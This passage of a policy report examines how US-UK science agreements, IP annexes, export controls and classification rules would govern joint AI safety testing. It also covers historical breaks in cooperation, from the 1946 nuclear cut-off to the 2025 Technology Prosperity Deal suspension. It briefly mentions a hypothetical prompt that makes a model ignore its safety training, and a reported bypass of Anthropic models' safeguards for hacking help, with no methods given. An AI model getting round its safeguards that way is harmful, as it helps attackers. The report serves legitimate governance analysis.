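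China IPR still found that the agreement has no exchange of information about patents that result from joint work, so another dispute like the one over 400 patents could start with the same lack of information. The Chinese text also translates "regulations" with a word for a lower-ranking kind of rule. China IPR warns that low-level officials could use this to bring back the old import restrictions. This has not happened, but a more careful check of the translation would have removed the risk.

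The agreement appears to remain in force in 2026, and its term runs until August 2029. In May, CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, cited its renewal as a sign that scientific cooperation had become more selective but had not stopped. But the room for such work is shrinking. In July the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions engaged in "problematic activities", which now includes 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University are among the additions.

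When the two presidents met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not list the science agreement among the eight outcomes, which is unsurprising because the renewed agreement leaves AI out. The two governments evidently still wanted to talk about AI risks, and they did so without any rules on ownership. Governments hardly need such rules to talk about risks, but they do need them to write and run tests together.

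### A joint test on a company's model

Suppose AISI and CAISI have signed an implementing arrangement that leaves Annex I unchanged. They write 200 hacking tasks to measure what AI models can do. British staff write 80, American staff write 80, and mixed teams write 40. The institutes then run the tasks on an American company's unreleased model, which stays on the company's computers. During the test, a British researcher finds a prompt that makes the model ignore its safety training.

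| Item | Default under Annex I | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 80 British tasks | Britain owns them; the US may use and license them in the US | Whether the US may show them to AI developers |
| 80 American tasks | The US owns them; Britain may use and license them in Britain | What ownership means where US copyright doesn't apply |
| 40 mixed tasks | Both governments own them | Rights in other countries |
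| Joint written report | Either government may publish it | Whether the company can object |
| The model's answers and scores | No clear rule | Who may keep, share or reuse them |
| The flaw | Confidential if it qualifies and someone identifies it in time | Who tells the company, and how soon |
| The model and its weights | No rights for either government | Access of any kind |

The territorial rule is the most dangerous default. It makes sense for a detector connector, which works just as well when more companies make it. But if CAISI let American developers practise on the British tasks, the tasks would be useless as a test. Britain might have no right to stop this, even though it would own the tasks. The institutes could prevent it with one sentence in their arrangement barring either from giving the tasks to anyone else without the other's consent.

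Copyright would be a weak substitute for that sentence. American law normally gives no domestic copyright in works that federal employees write as part of their jobs, but British law protects the work of British officials. AISI could argue that the project was producing property that American law doesn't protect. That claim would trigger immediate talks and, after three months without agreement, a right to stop the project. Nobody is likely to do this over a set of hacking tasks, but the arrangement should rule it out.

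Confidentiality is a better fit. The annex requires that "a person having the information" could gain an advantage from it, and that person need not be its owner. A developer with an advance copy of the tasks could make its model look better than a rival's. Unpublished tasks therefore have a decent claim to protection even though governments own them. The institutes should still mark every file before sharing it, as the Japanese agreement would require, because "timely" is too vague to rely on.

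Either government could publish the joint report anywhere under the licence for written results, even if the other would rather wait. Presumably they would first have to remove the company's secrets, but the annex doesn't specify which rule takes precedence when a safety finding is itself commercially sensitive. A finding that a model completed 150 of the 200 tasks, for example, could hurt the company and still be something the public ought to know. The institutes should agree on a publication procedure before they see the score.

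Nobody really owns the flaw, because it is a fact about the model that the company, AISI and CAISI can all know at once. If the British researcher also invented a filter that blocked the prompt, the annex would require AISI to disclose the invention promptly to CAISI. By default, the annex would not require AISI to disclose the flaw itself.

If the researcher had been on loan to CAISI and working on a project CAISI planned alone, CAISI's policies would govern rights in the filter. The institutes would probably want to settle this before the loan began.

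The company isn't a party to the treaty, so it can't start an arbitration under the annex if AISI leaks its secrets. It would have to rely on its contract with the institutes or on trade-secret law. Neither government gets any right to the model by testing it, and the annex doesn't oblige the company to fix the flaw.

The annex requires each government to secure the partner's rights from its "participants", but it doesn't define that term. A developer that helped write the tasks would probably be a participant, but one that only answered queries through a remote connection could plausibly deny being one. CAISI would then have no treaty duty to obtain anything from it for AISI.

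A contract modelled on ITER's treatment of trade secrets could fill much of this gap. The developer would let AISI and CAISI use its model's answers, and any confidential details they needed, for safety testing only. It would keep all rights in the model and get a short period to repair flaws before publication. The institutes would keep their test tasks and could reuse them on other companies' models. The developer would still have to agree to these terms, and it would probably ask to review the report before either government released it.

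## Export controls and classified information

Export controls and secrecy laws can bar a British tester from using the model, or an American tester from discussing the results, even if AISI and CAISI have agreed on who owns every test task. The 2017 US-UK agreement deals with export controls and secrecy in Annex II, which is one page long.

### What Annex II changes

Annex II, "Continued Security Obligations Under Each Party's Own National Laws", leaves national export law in force. In it, the two governments accept that export controls or classification may keep some information and technology out of a joint project. If Fermilab needed a licence to send a part to Daresbury before 2017, it still needs one.

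The annex, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published with the treaty, adds some procedures. A government that finds restricted information or equipment in a joint project must consult its partner about whether they can solve the problem to both sides' satisfaction. If the project produces something new that may need protection, "the appropriate officials" must be told immediately, although the annex doesn't specify which country's officials or who should tell them. Either government can also require the project's contracts or implementing arrangement to include detailed rules against illegal transfer.

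The UK and US governments expect that technology from joint work will "normally" be exportable between them, but exporters can't rely on this because legal controls may still apply. The two governments' 1958 nuclear defence agreement has a stronger clause. As amended in 2024, it expressly covers the exchange of export-controlled technology, according to the UK government's *UK USA Amendment Agreement Atomic Energy Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024).

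Unlike the US-Japan science agreement, Annex II doesn't ban classified defence information from joint work. But it has no rules for storing or handling secrets, so British and American agencies need another agreement for that.

### Quantum research: friendly statements, then licences

Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines. They may eventually break widely used encryption, so governments treat them as both a research field and a security problem.

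In December 2019 the US and Japan signed *The Tokyo Statement on Quantum Cooperation* (Cabinet Office, Japan), in which they stated their intention to hold workshops, exchange staff and share research methods and data "when appropriate". The statement refers to research security and intellectual property but not to export controls or the two countries' science agreement.

The US and Britain signed a similar statement in November 2021, reusing some of the wording. The *Joint statement on cooperation in quantum information sciences and technologies* (UK government, 2021) builds explicitly on the 2017 agreement and refers to "shared defense interests". It also lists "technology protection" as a topic for regular discussion, the closest either statement comes to export controls. Neither statement includes a budget or promises export licences.

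Less than three years later, on September 6, 2024, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for quantum exports to every country, including Britain and Japan. The controls cover quantum computers and related equipment, components, materials, software and technology, according to *Department of Commerce Releases Export Controls on Quantum Technologies* (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports with both civilian and military uses, made its rule much softer on allies by creating a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. The exception lets a company export a controlled item without applying for a licence if the destination country has equivalent controls on the same item. Only certain countries qualified at first (Morgan Lewis, *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership*,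 2024), and the bureau planned to add others as they introduced matching rules. Because eligibility depends on the item as well as the country, an ally could qualify for one quantum component and not for another.

Allies would normally coordinate such controls through international regimes, which add items only when every member agrees. Russia belongs to three of the four regimes that include the US, and cooperation in those three has suffered since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 (Fortnam, 2024, *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners*). With the new exception, friendly governments could match each other's rules without Russia's consent.

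For deemed exports, the bureau considers the foreign colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats a physicist who was born in China and has since become British as British. For most quantum technology, a deemed export needs authorisation only if the colleague comes from a country that the US treats as a security concern or places under an arms embargo. Even then, a general licence covers the exchange, and the employer reports on it every year.

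| What an American laboratory wants to do | Does it need to apply for a licence? | How the bureau treats an application |
|---|---|---|
| Ship a listed quantum item to Britain | No, if Britain is eligible for that item; otherwise yes | Presumes approval |
| Ship it to Brazil | Yes, unless Brazil becomes eligible | Decides case by case |
| Ship it to China | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| Show listed quantum technology to a British colleague in Illinois | No | Not applicable |
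| Show it to a Chinese colleague in Illinois | Usually no, because the general licence applies | Requires an annual report instead |

The bureau was lenient because quantum research depends on scarce expertise from all over the world. But it also asked the public what would happen if it removed the general licence, which must have worried laboratories with Chinese staff.

Little seems to have changed since. In December 2024, a Bureau of Industry and Security notice fixed cross-reference and other drafting errors. The annual reporting duty was still in the regulations in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*, so the general licence has apparently survived the change of administration.

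The two quantum statements did not get British or Japanese laboratories any of this favourable treatment. An ally gets it by controlling the same exports itself. A government that wants easier access to American AI models may therefore achieve more by changing its own export law than by signing another declaration on research.

### Why Washington cares about an ally's enforcement

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms manufacturer, supplied the controllers. Japan and Norway belonged to CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and its rules prohibited the sale. The exporters got their licences by describing the machines as simpler models.

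A Japanese trader who knew about the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine but dropped the matter after the company denied it. When the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Experts still dispute how much the machines helped, since the Soviet navy had started making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

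Japan raised its penalties and hired more export inspectors. Congress still barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, in a law President Reagan signed in August 1988, two months after signing the science agreement with Japan. Scientific cooperation survived the scandal, but US officials had learned that an ally could have the right rules and fail to enforce them. The quantum exception could miss such a failure because it compares only the technical content of countries' controls.

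### AUKUS and the attempt to do without licences

The US and Britain had already tried to remove arms-export licences for trusted companies. Under their Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty, approved British companies and government sites can receive many American defence items without a licence. In return, Britain has to treat the items as government secrets. The UK government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020) explains that even unclassified items get a "RESTRICTED" marking and fall under the Official Secrets Act. A company buying an ordinary American part may well prefer to apply for a licence to avoid these restrictions.

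AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the US formed in 2021, produced a broader exemption. Since September 1, 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to trade many defence items and services without an American arms-export licence. Congress had made this conditional on the other two countries having export controls comparable to American ones. The State Department could not certify this in April 2024 but did so in August. By then Australia had passed a law, very close to the American rule on deemed exports, making it an offence to give controlled technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit.

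The AUKUS export-control exemption excludes some technologies, including much missile technology and naval nuclear propulsion. The partners therefore still need other legal arrangements for some of their most important joint work, including nuclear-powered submarines, the best-known AUKUS project. A similar list of exclusions for AI would probably start with the weights of the most capable models.

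There is little evidence about the exemption's results. The Australian government expected it to cover more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed an arms licence. That forecast measures how much trade could use the exemption, not how many companies do use it or whether joint projects now start sooner, which would be the better test.

The AUKUS exemption applies to arms, which the State Department licenses. The Commerce Department has its own rules for items with civilian uses, including AI models, and it introduced worldwide quantum controls within a week of the exemption. ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* describes the two departments as seeking closer alignment with allies by opposite means. An ally can therefore gain easier access to American weapons technology and face new paperwork for a laboratory instrument in the same month.

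### How a science agreement carries secrets

The US and British governments wrote two older science agreements for work that could involve secrets. The first, from July 2002, covers research on detecting and protecting against chemical and biological weapons. The US Department of Energy and the British defence secretary are responsible for it.

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Co-operation in Research and Development of Weapons Detection and Protection-Related Technologies* (2005) relies on existing security rules instead of creating its own secrecy system. Article 8 requires both sides to store, handle and send classified material under a general security agreement that the two governments signed in 1961 and a 1984 annex on industry. Scientists therefore don't have to negotiate new storage and transport rules for every subject, although each implementing arrangement must include provisions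 on classified information. Neither side may pass the other's classified information to a third country without permission, and the duty to protect it continues after the agreement ends.

Article 14 states that technology for a joint project may need an American or British export licence, so even a scientist with a security clearance may have to wait for one before receiving an instrument.

The 2002 agreement also has a category called "sensitive information", which it doesn't define. A partner can't give such information to anyone outside the cooperation without the sender's written consent. Britain protects it as national security information, and the US protects it as information that a foreign government has provided in confidence. This category would suit unpublished AI tests better than the 2017 agreement's rules on business secrets. For example, a set of test questions about growing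 dangerous viruses may have no commercial value, and officials may not want to classify it because many of the people who need it have no clearance.

The second agreement, from December 2004, covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power and communications networks. The US Department of State's *Cooperation in Science and Technology for Critical Infrastructure Protection* lists its areas of work, which include assessing vulnerabilities, testing prototypes in real or simulated conditions, and protecting automated control systems. In 2012 the two governments replaced one clause to raise the highest classification level for material under the agreement to "TOP SECRET". The letters in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Cooperation in Science and Technology for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012) show that the American embassy proposed the change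 on April 19 and the British government accepted it on May 22.

Testing whether an AI model can break into a water company's control system fits the 2004 agreement well. The two governments could probably run a classified evaluation under that agreement without relying on the 2017 one. Other American agencies would have to do much of the work, since CAISI's evaluations are unclassified.

Secrecy causes a problem in AI safety testing that it doesn't cause in weapons research, because the people who can fix a dangerous model work for its developer and many of them have no clearance. If the two governments classified an entire test report, the engineers who needed it most might not be allowed to read it. The governments could instead classify only the details of an attack and give the developer an unclassified description of the weakness.

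### Japan's late start on clearances

This kind of cooperation depends on each country having a way to vet people for access to secrets. Allies long criticised Japan for lacking a full clearance system. A 2013 Japanese law created clearances for secrets about defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, but almost everyone who holds one works for the government. An engineer at a Japanese company could have the right expertise for a joint project but be unable to get the clearance to join it.

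In May 2024 Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information, which took effect a year later. The government can now designate sensitive information about critical infrastructure and supply chains and clear company employees to see it. With the employee's consent, officials check matters such as criminal records, debts, drinking habits and the nationality of close relatives. Someone who leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with ten under the 2013 state secrets law.

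A report on how an AI model could attack Japan's power grid would plausibly qualify as information about critical infrastructure under Japan's security clearance law, so Japanese AI engineers could work on such reports with American colleagues. But the law doesn't oblige the US to accept Japanese clearances or share anything, and it is too new for anyone to know whether allies will trust the system. Britain's position is much easier, because British and American officials have exchanged secrets under the same agreement for more than 60 years.

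### When export law reached AI models

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, the first American attempt to control AI models through export law. The rule required licences for exporting the unpublished weights of the most capable models, with an exception for organisations based in 18 allied countries, including Britain and Japan. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and its policy is not to enforce it. A developer that wanted to send its weights to Britain therefore faced no enforced American export control designed for model weights.

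On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and got unrestricted help with hacking. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

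In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy pointed out that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. This was an extreme application of the deemed-export principle. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

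The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Lawfare explains that this avoids the delay of making a public rule. Such letters are fairly common for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but no earlier one had covered every foreigner everywhere.

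On June 26 a second letter exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

The legal basis for the order was weak in places. One of the two provisions the department cited allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The Harvard Law Review found it odd to use a provision about particular countries to restrict all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown considers the risk real, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent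 for responding to it with a worldwide licence requirement.

For AISI, the most important legal question is whether using an American model from abroad counts as an export. Remote testing does not send the model's weights or source code across a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Members of Congress have also proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, suggesting that they think it lacks that power now. The June letter was based on the view that remote use is an export, in which case AISI could need an American licence to query an American model.

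An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond the government's powers. The department withdrew the restrictions within weeks, so the court may never have to rule on that argument.

According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic had another possible argument, because American export rules exempt some software that is already widely available. It might work for a model with millions of users, but it wouldn't help AISI test one before release.

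The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that the department had published no criteria and given no notice, and argued that using export controls so arbitrarily discredits them. I find this persuasive even if the danger was real, because a foreign testing institute can prepare for a strict rule only if it knows what the rule is.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the June settlement covered only those two models, so the underlying threat remains. That threat has also made voluntary requests harder to refuse. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary the government's pre-release reviews can be after such an order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's sources, who said in July that the government now had to approve the lists of partners who get early access to some Anthropic and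 OpenAI models. The White House described participation as voluntary. By September, the White House had kept a new Anthropic model from AISI just by requesting it.

### What an AI arrangement could do about it

An implementing arrangement between AISI and CAISI could make Annex II's duty to consult much more useful, though it could not exempt anyone from export law. If the two institutes had been testing Mythos 5 under such an arrangement in June 2026, the US government would have had to consult Britain about the restriction. Annex II sets no deadline, so American officials could have waited until the restriction ended. The arrangement could require them to call a named British official within a day. It could also require them to say which part of a test was the problem, so that the rest could continue.

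This should be easier than it sounds, because CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security are both part of the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick was the secretary responsible for both when he signed the letter to Anthropic. If the department itself signed the arrangement, the promise to consult could cover its export officials as well as its AI testers.

Only the US government can grant an exemption from its export controls. The Commerce Department could write a licence exception for allied governments' testing institutes, using either of two existing exceptions as a model. Following the quantum exception would require Britain to place equivalent export controls on its own advanced models. Few frontier models come from Britain, so this would cost British companies little today, but it could become expensive if Britain produced more of them.

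The department also has an older exception for agencies of cooperating governments. It would suit AISI better because it depends on who receives the item and doesn't require matching controls. But the department chose not to offer it for the new quantum items, which suggests it might hesitate to offer it for frontier models too.

Either exception would have to account for the nationalities of AISI's staff. If AISI let a French researcher use a controlled American model in London, American law could treat that as a further export to France. The quantum rule sensibly restricts only people from countries of concern. Without a similar provision, AISI might have to choose its testers by nationality.

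An exception would protect AISI from routine delays, but not from a White House determined to exclude it. The Commerce Department could send a developer a new letter that excluded British testers by name, and the 2017 agreement would require the department only to discuss the matter with the British government.

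## How agreements have been suspended and restored

In 1946 the US government cut Britain off from nuclear weapons research that British scientists had contributed to, and the exchange took 12 years to recover. Later breaks in scientific cooperation have mostly been shorter or less complete. Their causes range from a war to a dispute over food standards. The legal means have included an act of Congress and a committee's failure to make a decision.

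| Break | Cause | What allowed it | What stopped | What continued | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK, nuclear weapons, 1946 | Congress wanted to keep atomic secrets in American hands | A new US law | Exchange of weapon and plant designs | Joint buying of uranium | A changed US law and a treaty, both in 1958 |
| CERN and Russia, 2022-24 | The invasion of Ukraine | The end of a five-year term | Work with Russian institutes | Work with the Dubna institute and with Russians employed elsewhere | None |
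| EU and UK, research funding, 2021-23 | A dispute over Northern Ireland | An association that nobody had completed | EU grants to British institutions | Participation at Britain's own expense | A political settlement, then membership from 2024 |
| US and UK, Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | A dispute over food and digital rules | A clause tying the deal to trade talks | Work under the deal | Older agreements and fusion research | Partial, since February 2026 |

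### The wartime promises and the law of 1946

President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed in Quebec in August 1943 to pool their work on the atomic bomb. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it on anyone else or pass on its secrets. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, they signed a short note agreeing that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it.

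Congress knew nothing about either promise. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials couldn't find their copy of the Hyde Park note, apparently because someone had misfiled it among naval papers.

In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put nearly all information about making atomic weapons and their fuel into a new legal category, "restricted data". The law barred officials from sharing it with any foreign country, including Britain, even when British scientists had produced it. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's sponsor, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would have written the law differently if he had known about the wartime promises to Britain.

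The US and Britain kept buying uranium together because Britain had influence over some of the supply, which gave British officials something to bargain with. When leading senators learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, they insisted on ending it. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and let the US have more of the ore in return for information on a short list of technical subjects. Talks on a fuller exchange collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in early 1950. Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had been passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union, so Congress had had reason to worry about leaks.

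Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American leaders became much more interested in pooling Western science. In the summer of 1958, Congress amended the law to let the US share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own, a condition only Britain met. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the amendment on July 2. The next day, the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored American help with Britain's nuclear weapons.

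### Letting the sender judge the risk

The 1958 agreement doesn't entitle Britain to any particular secret. Under Article I, a government can send information or equipment only if it determines that the cooperation will promote its own defence and security and "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to them. This wording is from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials has compiled with later amendments.

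Sharing weapon designs requires a further test. If British engineers want American data on how a warhead component ages, American officials must first decide that sending it passes the test in Article I. They must then consult Britain and decide that the data is necessary to improve Britain's ability to design, develop or make weapons. If they refuse, Britain can ask for more talks, but the agreement rules out any outside procedure for settling disputes. National law still applies, so Congress could in principle restrict sharing again, as it did in 1946.

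This promise has lasted for 68 years, although it looks weak. One likely reason is that a government that can refuse a single item has little need to end the whole agreement to protect a secret. Leaving the agreement is also much harder than using it sparingly. Either side can end the main exchange of information with a year's notice, but ending the rest takes the consent of both. Anything one side has already received stays protected afterwards.

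Until recently, the article under which the US transfers nuclear material and weapon parts to Britain had an expiry date, and the two governments had to keep renewing it, most recently to the end of 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) removes that date. If a dispute had arisen in a renewal year, either government could easily have stopped the transfers by not renewing the article. The amendment removes that option but leaves the sender's right to refuse transfers unchanged.

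An AI agreement could apply the sender's test to unpublished evaluations, since each institute would want a say over its most dangerous material. The test would work less well for access to models. In nuclear weapons cooperation, each government owns secrets the other wants, so each has a reason not to refuse too often. But American companies own most of the models AISI wants to test, so the US government would be the only one with much to refuse.

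### CERN and Russia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to a group of mostly European states. Its break with Russia was not between allies, since Russia was never a member and most members were arming Ukraine against it. The case is still useful because CERN had to take apart a large scientific relationship and chose carefully which parts to end.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked on CERN's experiments, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. They worked under an agreement that the Russian government and CERN signed in April 2019, which also provided for Russia to take a larger part in the laboratory's work (TASS's *Russia-CERN cooperation agreement terminated on December 1* (2024)).

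CERN's governing council froze new cooperation with Russia in March 2022 and announced in June that it intended to let their agreement expire rather than cancel it early. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The council made its final decision in December 2023, less than two weeks before the notice deadline for its agreement with Belarus, Russia's ally in the war, which was due to renew on June 27, 2024. The Russian agreement ended on November 30, 2024, 33 months after the invasion.

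Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reported that scientists who already held CERN passes could use them until the last day, but that CERN issued no new ones to people from Russian or Belarusian institutions. CERN ended the main agreement and also the memoranda through which Russian institutes took part in individual experiments, according to the council resolution quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*.

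The resolution did not apply to Russian citizens who worked for institutes outside Russia. According to a CERN spokesman cited by Dawn, the decision affected fewer than 500 scientists by late 2024, and around 90 others had kept their place by moving to laboratories outside Russia. When those scientists moved, Russia lost their expertise but the experiments kept it.

CERN treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research differently. The institute is in Dubna, north of Moscow, but it is legally an international organisation with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. The council decided not to terminate that agreement, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, but kept the restrictions of March 2022. Under those restrictions, the research continued, but the two organisations withdrew each other's observer status, barred each other's scientists from their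 councils and committees, and cancelled their joint conferences.

The result is hard to defend on principle. A physicist in Moscow lost access to CERN's data, while a physicist in Dubna, also in Russia and working on the same experiment, kept it. CERN's researchers disagreed about the whole policy, with some wanting to condemn the war and others hoping to keep a channel open. But each scientist's access depended on the legal form of their employer, not on the quality of their work or anyone's view of the war.

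### Britain, Switzerland and the EU's research money

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of about €95 billion. Countries outside the EU can "associate" with it, which means they pay in and their researchers compete for grants on nearly the same terms as everyone else. Britain and the EU agreed in principle in December 2020 that Britain would associate, but left the final step to a joint committee.

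The committee didn't take that step for almost three years. Britain and the EU were in a dispute over customs checks between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom, and the European Commission would not complete the association while it lasted. Britain called this a breach of the 2020 trade agreement and began formal consultations in August 2022. The Commission made the reasonable legal argument that the agreement set no deadline, and Britain never got a ruling on it.

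British researchers could still join Horizon projects if someone else paid for them, but they could not normally lead one. Winners of the EU's most prestigious individual grants had to move to an institution in an eligible country or give up the money. The British government promised to pay successful applicants what they would have received from the EU, which soon cost more than £1 billion. This guarantee kept many projects going, but it could not replace the chance to lead them. It is also hard to count the partnerships that European scientists never proposed because they weren't sure Britain would be allowed in.

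Britain and the EU settled the Northern Ireland dispute in February 2023, but then spent another six months arguing about money. Britain joined the Horizon research programme in January 2024 and did not have to pay for the years it had missed.

Similarly, the Commission left Switzerland out of Horizon Europe after the Swiss government walked away from talks on a general treaty with the EU in May 2021. It had already restricted Swiss participation in EU research in 2014, after Swiss voters backed limits on immigration. Swiss researchers regained access to most of the programme in 2025, after negotiators finished a wider package of agreements. In all of these cases, science was used as leverage in a dispute about something else, and scientists could do little to end it.

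Joining Horizon Europe doesn't guarantee access to sensitive subjects. The law that created the programme lets the European Commission reserve a project for EU members, or for members and selected partners, if the project affects the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. In 2021 the Commission proposed using this power to keep British, Swiss and Israeli researchers out of some quantum and space projects. It softened the proposal after universities and several member governments objected. A country that pays its full share can therefore still face extra conditions on the most strategically valuable work. AI safety testing would be an obvious candidate for such conditions.

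If an agreement takes too long to restore, one partner may no longer want it. This is partly why the break in fusion research became permanent. Britain left Euratom as part of Brexit, but European scientists kept running experiments on the Joint European Torus, a fusion machine near Oxford, until it closed in December 2023. In its final months they set a world record for the energy released by fusion. Britain could have rejoined Euratom's research programme when it joined Horizon, but it decided to spend up to £650 million on its own programme instead, partly because British fusion researchers and companies had made other plans during the long wait. That decision also kept Britain outside the EU's share of ITER.

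### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The US and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on September 18, 2025. According to the text published by the White House, its AI part covers joint research programmes on subjects such as cancer medicine, shared use of public computers, and exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. It also includes a partnership between CAISI and AISI, which are to work on measurement methods, study the most advanced models and exchange staff.

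For fusion, which comes under civil nuclear energy, the governments plan to coordinate their experimental machines and data and to bring their regulations closer together. In quantum technology, they plan a joint taskforce to compare the performance of rival computers, a competition to find useful algorithms, and exchanges between companies.

The memorandum is not binding and commits neither government to spend anything. Either side can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they can't agree on a date. These terms are ordinary for a memorandum. Unusually, though, the deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. The memorandum doesn't define substantive progress or name anyone to judge it.

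The US government used that gap within three months. On December 15, 2025, British officials confirmed that the US had suspended the deal the week before (Daily Sabah's *US reportedly suspends recent technology deal with UK*, citing the Financial Times). A day later Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and had negotiated similar deals in Asia, wrote that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before work could resume (Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*).

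American officials objected to British rules on food and industrial goods. They also raised Britain's regulation of digital companies, according to a New York Times report summarised by TechInformed. None of the reported complaints concerned AI testing, fusion or quantum research. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) described the suspension as leverage in the trade talks, which is the most natural reading.

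The US did not have to give 180 days' notice because it was not withdrawing from the deal. It only had to judge that trade talks were going too slowly, and Britain had no promise to enforce. The British technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in January 2026 that the deal was a "political and policy-level understanding" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). When asked two weeks later whether the US had suspended it, he said only that Britain looked forward to "resuming work" (Parallel Parliament).

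Talks restarted in February 2026. By the end of that month the governments were discussing who would oversee the joint projects and when these would be delivered, according to another of Narayan's answers on Parallel Parliament. The memorandum provides for a working group of ministers within six months of the day it becomes operative. Members of Parliament asked about it in the spring and got no clear reply. The answer of June 5, in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentions continuing talks between ministers but not the group. Nobody has announced when the memorandum became operative, so it is hard to say whether the group is late.

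In August the British government signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax after President Donald Trump threatened 100% tariffs (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users, and most of the companies that pay it are American. In late October *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still called the deal's revival "partial", with the tax and Britain's online safety rules unresolved. Companies have also dropped some of the investments they announced alongside the deal. Energy costs, regulation and local opposition to data centres may have contributed to those decisions as much as the suspension did.

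### Japan and South Korea got different terms

The Japanese deal has no trade condition. It took effect as soon as both governments signed it in Tokyo on October 28, 2025, under the Governments of the United States and Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). Like the British deal, it isn't binding, commits no money, and has a 180-day exit. It covers AI, quantum technology and fusion, including work on Japan's JT-60SA machine, which the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) calls "unique". It also includes a plan to "refocus" CAISI's partnership with Japan's AI safety institute towards promoting innovation.

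*US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) describes the South Korean deal, signed the same week, as very similar to the Japanese and British ones, and mentions no trade condition in it. *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (MLex, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry it out. British ministers were still discussing how to restart their own deal at that time.

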